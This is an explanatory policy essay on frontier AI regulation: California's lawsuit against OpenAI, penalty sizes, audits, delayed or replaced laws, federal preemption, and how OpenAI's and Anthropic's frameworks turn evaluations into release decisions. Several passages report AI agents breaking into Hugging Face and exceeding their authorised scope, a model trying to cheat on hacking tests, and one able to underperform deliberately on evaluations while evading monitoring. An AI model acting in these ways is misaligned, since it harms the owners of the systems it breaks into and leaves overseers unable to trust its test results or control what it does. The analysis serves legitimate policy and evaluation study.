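The attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, not over GPT-5.3-Codex. He had opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims by the state against OpenAI. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is for public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects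 a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

Neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework. That may be part of why they appeal to the state, which can argue about what OpenAI did and told the public without first winning a dispute over the framework's wording. General laws also cover conduct that SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident might miss.

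OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, but his office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered, L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

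Besides money, California is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a judge agreed, the state would use a general consumer-protection law to obtain the specific safeguards that its AI law leaves to the developer.

### Penalties compared with revenue

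A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns about $38,000 a minute, so the maximum SB 53 penalty for a single violation, $1 million, equals about 26 minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California would have to prove 600 violations at the maximum penalty to reach the same sum.

The difference is smaller for smaller companies. At $500 million in revenue, where SB 53's full duties begin, $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $15 million.

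The lawsuit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each and held both OpenAI defendants liable for all of them, the total would be $400,000. A company earning $20 billion a year makes that in under 11 minutes. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger total, and California is also asking it to take away any profits from unlawful conduct. Losing those profits and having to comply with the court orders could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

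Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it gains from breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. In purely financial terms, a fine deters only if

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose delaying a release to finish a safeguard would cost our $20 billion company 1% of its annual revenue, or $200 million. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it from releasing early, even if detection were certain. The maximum EU fine would deter it only if the company thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. The chance of a maximum fine is probably lower than that, because the Commission sets fines according to the gravity and duration of the breach.

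This calculation leaves out companies' concerns about their reputation, customers and private lawsuits, but those pressures exist without SB 53. The law's fines add little pressure on the largest developers unless the state can prove many violations. In the EU, the size of the fine is less of a problem than the Commission's ability to detect and prove a breach.

### Auditors as a check on developers

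Several of these weaknesses are problems of verification. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties in the EU rely on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to be ready to use stronger measures than information requests, up to fines and removal from the market.

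A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Unlike a fine, this would reward companies for submitting to outside checks. But a lenient certifier would be dangerous, because its approval would make it harder for injured people to win compensation.

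In its 2025 form, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and gave the public a way to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment makes it easier to identify auditors who do poor work, but neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires a developer to hire an auditor.

An independent auditor could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by asking, before the release, which safeguards a High cyber rating required and how OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy. The auditor would have needed access to the model and internal records before the release, but the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may come months after a release.

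## Laws delayed, narrowed or repealed before they could work

A law restrains developers only while it is in force, and politicians have blocked, postponed or replaced several of the best-known AI rules before anyone had to comply with them. A law has failed only if it takes effect and doesn't do its job, or if companies cannot reasonably comply with it. When a governor or a parliament drops a law for other reasons, the case shows a separate weakness, which is that such laws may not last.

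### California's veto of SB 1047

The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million, twenty times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

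Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and also applies regardless of how a model is used, so his stated objection can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047. It doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model.

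The California governor's veto provides no evidence about whether audits work. Illinois has since passed a law requiring yearly audits, but they start two years later than California's would have.

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training models above 10^26 operations to notify the federal government and share the results of their red-team tests. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

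The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" without identifying a defect in the revoked order. The revocation was a political choice. It was also easy, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers of a legislature.

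### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

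The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were behind schedule. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to work out what that means in engineering terms. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what was enough, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a law failing. Legislators set a date that depended on other people's work and allowed too little time for delays. They still had a choice of remedy, and a sixteen-month postponement was generous. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, helped by a Code of Practice that was ready beforehand.

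### Colorado's replacement of its AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also dealt with decisions about people rather than frontier models. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on revisions in 2025, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

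That delay gave the law's opponents time to challenge it before it took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, about two months after the law was originally due to take effect. The company argued that the law would force it to redesign the outputs of its Grok model to fit Colorado's view of fairness. The US Department of Justice moved to join the case on 24 April. This was the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).

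On 27 April a federal magistrate judge issued an order pausing enforcement of the law. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that xAI and the state's attorney general had both asked for it. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI agreed to hold that request until the state had finished its detailed rules. No judge had decided whether the law was constitutional. Several accounts describe the order as blocking the law, but these details make it look less drastic.

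Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May.

| | Law of 2024 | Replacement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | Duty of care to prevent it | No such duty |
| **Risk management** | Impact assessments and a risk-management programme | None |
| **People affected** | Notice, correction and appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction and human review |
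| **Small firms** | Exemption | No exemption |
| **Starting date** | 30 June 2026, after one postponement | 1 January 2027 |

Even the new date is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's challenge could delay it. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October.

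Colorado's legislature changed its law mainly by choice. The governor had wanted changes from the start, a working group had prepared them, and they passed by wide margins. The lawsuit added urgency and may have had more influence than that, but it didn't establish a flaw in the law. No company ever had to complete an impact assessment under the 2024 Act, so nobody knows whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination.

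### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that Congress overrides state laws with national standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws placed in a large budget bill, set very few national standards. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

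President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order can't repeal state AI laws, but it can make them expensive to keep. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. It also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration judges too burdensome.

The administration also pressured states directly. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

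In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state had by then replaced. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's measures was a statute.

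The FRONTIER Act would be one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out a bill that is stronger than the state laws in several ways:

- Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and the very largest would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.
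- Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a breach lasting 30 days could cost $30 million.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless renewed.

In exchange, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this would replace state rules with federal ones, but it would prevent a state from going further if the federal rules proved too weak.

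On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing this ceiling with "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it is more protective than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A state law with a shorter deadline but smaller fines would be harder to classify, and Trahan has not released the full text, which might settle such cases.

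### After the midterm elections

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that preempts state AI rules. In September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

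*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. She is in a stronger position to do so since the November elections, which gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Preemption on the industry's terms now looks unlikely.

A strong federal law is not much closer, though. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. At a panel on 1 December, a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about preemption, but none expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

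The states are more likely to act. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

### The White House accord

While Congress was debating preemption, the administration obtained promises from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally binding, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method or auditor.

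The accord does have the advantage of speed over the laws. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. But a company faces no penalty for missing the accord's dates, and it chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor will examine. Its main legal risk is that a state could sue if it falsely told the public it had met its promises, as California has done over OpenAI's descriptions of its testing.

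### The case for waiting

The EU used the best argument for delay, which is that a duty produces paperwork and disputes if nobody can translate it into a test. Audits have the same problem. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standard.

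Conflicting state rules are a second reason. Schruers's example was online safety, where some laws require a service to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argues that the strictest state in effect sets the rules for any business operating nationwide. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort out the conflicts, but a small one may have to leave a state.

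These are serious objections to broad laws like Colorado's, whose replacement dropped the exemption for small firms. They are much weaker against the state frontier laws, which largely spare small firms and closely resemble one another.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $39 billion from cheaper procurement. For the procurement figure, he assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise its adoption by 20%, which gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts for professional services.

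The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He adds up the extra output over ten years, about $3.2 trillion, and counts 17.3% of it as federal revenue.

Wagener wrongly credits all of this growth to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. If state laws held back a tenth of the growth, the tax gain would be $56 billion, but he offers no evidence for any particular share. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had used a different growth forecast and put the total at up to $269 billion. Both totals also cover state AI laws of every kind and leave out any harm the laws might prevent, which makes them close to useless for judging a law like SB 53.

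### What waiting costs

Opponents of preemption reply that its supporters compare state laws with a coherent federal law that doesn't exist. The New York State Senate's opinion piece *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* describes the real alternative as "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". That description is fair given the record since July 2025. Congress has repeatedly considered blocking state AI laws but has not yet passed its own rules for frontier developers.

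Delay also spares companies compliance costs while exposing people to harms they may never know about. A European whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a job in early 2027 will not be protected by the Act's high-risk duties. A pause of a few years could span several generations of frontier models, which is why Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he criticised a proposed three-year freeze on state laws.

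When a law doesn't take effect, lawmakers also lose the chance to learn from it. Under SB 1047, outside auditors would have begun examining frontier developers in 2026, the year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The auditors might have missed the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing, but legislators would have had their audits to learn from when writing the next law.

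## How a test result becomes a constraint on a developer

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to the developer, so a worrying test result delays or changes a release only if the company's safety framework or its executives require it. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its first framework on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone create a dangerous weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI's framework has the same basic structure.

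### OpenAI's framework, step by step

The first step is to name a danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the company can measure it and identify a plausible route from it to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of harm in its definition of catastrophic risk.

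OpenAI then sets a threshold. A model is "High" in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Testers can't attack real companies to find out whether a model meets this threshold, so they need proxy tests.

To choose these for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It matched a benchmark to each skill and set a cutoff score:

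- **Finding advanced flaws:** professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
- **Working consistently:** CVE-Bench, which uses real vulnerabilities in web applications.
- **Running an attack from start to finish:** Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks.

OpenAI treats passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Its emulated networks, for example, have no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack.

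A developer can base a test's cutoff on how well human experts do. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists wrote 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, and 12 experts with PhDs answered them. OpenAI set the cutoff at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, which was only 36.4%, or about 57 correct answers. When OpenAI assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide the model's abilities.

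After the tests, staff send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside testing. It also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

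GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three cyber cutoffs. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, only three points above its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for a High rating. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance. Other evidence may have separated the two models, but a cutoff can make a small difference in scores decisive.

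A High rating obliges OpenAI to put safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model, and to protect the model from theft. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether the rating also required safeguards for internal use.

### How OpenAI's levels compare with Anthropic's

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for new ones.

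| Level | What the model can do | What the company has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release; security against theft |
| **Anthropic, non-novel weapons** | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against theft |
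| **OpenAI, Critical** | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| **Anthropic, novel weapons** | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop and deploy a new weapon | Protections at least as strong as those for non-novel weapons, covering more kinds of use |

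The lower levels are similar. Both concern a person with basic training and a known kind of weapon, although Anthropic's definition also includes deploying the weapon.

The upper levels differ more, and Anthropic's looks harder to reach. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by helping an expert with a new pathogen, even if the expert still did much of the work. Anthropic's level requires the model to replace expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have, at every stage from designing a weapon to disseminating it. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

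OpenAI also promises a stronger response, since its framework requires a halt, whereas Anthropic promises to extend protections it already has. Anthropic recommends more than that for the industry as a whole. At the upper level, it says, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for non-novel weapons but gives no such assurance for novel ones.

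Both companies leave the final standard vague. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework gives no number for this. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair for release decisions, where OpenAI has the most discretion, but the framework commits the company more firmly to testing its models and publishing information about the results.

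### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Testers need only one working attack on a well-defended system to know that a model can write one, but they can't rule out the ability from failed attempts.

Suppose testers give a model 60 independent trials of a dangerous task and it fails every time. They want to know how high its true success rate, p, could still be. The chance of failing all 60 trials is (1 − p)^60. For an upper limit at 95% confidence, they find the rate at which this would happen only one time in twenty:

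(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

The model could therefore still succeed up to about 5% of the time, a limit estimated by dividing three by the number of trials (3/60). Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 straight failures, and below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. Running that many trials is practical when a computer can mark the answers, but hardly possible when each trial involves a person in a laboratory.

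A 5% success rate matters if the user can try again. At a rate of 4.9%, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If the 60 trials are 12 tasks attempted five times each, a model that fails a task once may fail it every time for the same reason. In the worst case the testers have only 12 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 22%.

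Even from many trials, testers learn little about conditions they didn't try. An attacker might have better software tools or more patience, or might fine-tune the model. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) discloses that some of its evaluations under its first policy lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

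The same problem affects tests of whether a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledging that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

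A model might also fail on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The statistics above don't allow for this, because they count each failure as a genuine attempt.

### Treating a level as reached "as a precaution"

Developers have responded by applying the safeguards once they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, instead of waiting for proof. OpenAI did this for cyber capabilities with GPT-5.3-Codex.

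OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk. At that pace, a developer that started building safeguards only after a model had reached that level would finish them too late.

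Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

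Precaution puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is best placed to reduce that uncertainty with better tests. Customers bear some of the burden too, because safeguards can interrupt harmless work. The approach works only when the safeguards for the level already exist and the company can afford them. A developer that has promised to stop all development at a threshold has a much stronger reason to insist on proof that a model has reached it.

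### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding partly to the test results and partly to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

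By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's researchers worried that Astra might have seen some of the test material in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used two previously unknown flaws in its attacks. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

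OpenAI released Astra two days later with some functions blocked. Users could ask it to review code for security flaws but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

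The tests clearly changed what OpenAI released and how it worked on the model. It's less clear that OpenAI followed its framework's rule for Critical models, which is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused some work in August but continued smaller-scale training, and it restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it announced the Critical rating, in the same post where it declared the safeguards sufficient.

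OpenAI could read the framework to mean that the duty to halt never arose, because "cannot rule out" is not a finding that a model is Critical. But in February the same degree of doubt was enough for OpenAI to apply its High safeguards in full. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and was still rewriting it in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

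OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it shelved the public release planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Withholding a dangerous function from most customers, as OpenAI did with the earlier Astra, is of limited help when a model exceeds its instructions while doing ordinary work.

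### When a company rewrites its own thresholds

OpenAI can change the rules under which it made these decisions, as can every developer with a voluntary framework. Anthropic's policy, for example, has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Some of the changes were minor. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible, but it was still relaxing a deadline it had missed.

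The February 2026 rewrite changed the central commitment. The 2024 version had retained a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It also found its old lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now asks instead for a strong argument that a model is safe.

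The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
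- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

It added other obligations in return. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify them, and share the full text with at least 200 employees. If a highly capable model is involved and the public version leaves out important information, outside experts must review the report and publish their findings. These duties help outsiders see a bad decision but don't prevent Anthropic from making one.

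Developers can also change how they define their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying the change would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier wording was about a model that assisted moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold appears to be higher, because a model can assist a team long before it can replace the team's best scientist.

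OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only if a competitor has already released such a model.

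Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive for a single company, because pausing alone might reduce risk very little if several rivals were close behind. But every rival can make the same argument, and then none of them has to stop. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, writing that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments.

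### Tests with legal force

California's SB 53 provides part of the constraint by requiring a developer to follow the framework it has published. Companies have begun to write separate documents for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The document applies the relevant parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that current law does not require. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If a company keeps its most ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers, the state may find them harder to enforce.

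In the EU, officials can use test results against a company regardless of what its own framework contains. When the Commission decides under Article 51 whether a model below the compute threshold has systemic risk, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the model's size, training data, number of users, and benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. The evaluations can cover how autonomously the model works, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use.

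The annex doesn't set a score that a model must stay below. This lets the Commission consider new tests without changing the law, but a provider can't be sure in advance how officials will weigh a result. A bad result brings heavier duties but doesn't block a release.

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is more mechanical because it sets pass rates on banks of test questions. The "T" in its name marks it as a recommended standard, so it has force mainly because regulators can use it when they review a service.

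A pass rate is easy to check, and the company can't reinterpret it after a bad result. But it permits a fixed share of failures. Under a hypothetical rule that a service must answer 90% of 1,000 questions acceptably, a service could give 100 unacceptable answers and pass. Chance also matters near the threshold. A service whose true rate was 89% would pass about one time in six, and if it could take the test five times with fresh questions, it would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

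This way of testing may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate answers, where each failure does limited harm. It is a poor way to test for help with weapons, because one complete answer could do serious harm. To be 95% confident that a model gives such help less than once in a thousand requests, a regulator would need about 3,000 varied attempts with no failures.

Fixed tests also lose their value as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes a model of benchmark quality in which a question separates systems best when its difficulty is close to what the leading ones can manage. A legal pass mark therefore needs someone with the authority and expertise to replace the questions faster than legislators usually amend a law.

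## Whether benchmark scores measure the danger in question

Anyone who sets a threshold by a test score assumes that the test measures the danger they care about. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it claims to. The idea comes from psychology, where testers had to justify measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Safety testers rely on proxy tests for a similar reason.

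### An example from school mathematics

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates construct validity with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is the share of a model's final answers that exactly match the key.

A model can fail a GSM8K problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic mistake, even if its reasoning is sound. It can also succeed without reasoning if it saw the answer in training. Models did significantly worse on similar, newly written questions, which suggests that they had seen some of the original answers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they want more justification before anyone treats it as a measure of general logical reasoning.

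Tests of danger usually require a longer inference. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about errors in virology experiments. Even if the score is accurate, concluding that the model would help a novice make a virus requires assuming that the questions cover the steps where novices get stuck, that a novice would know what to ask, and that written advice is enough for work done by hand.

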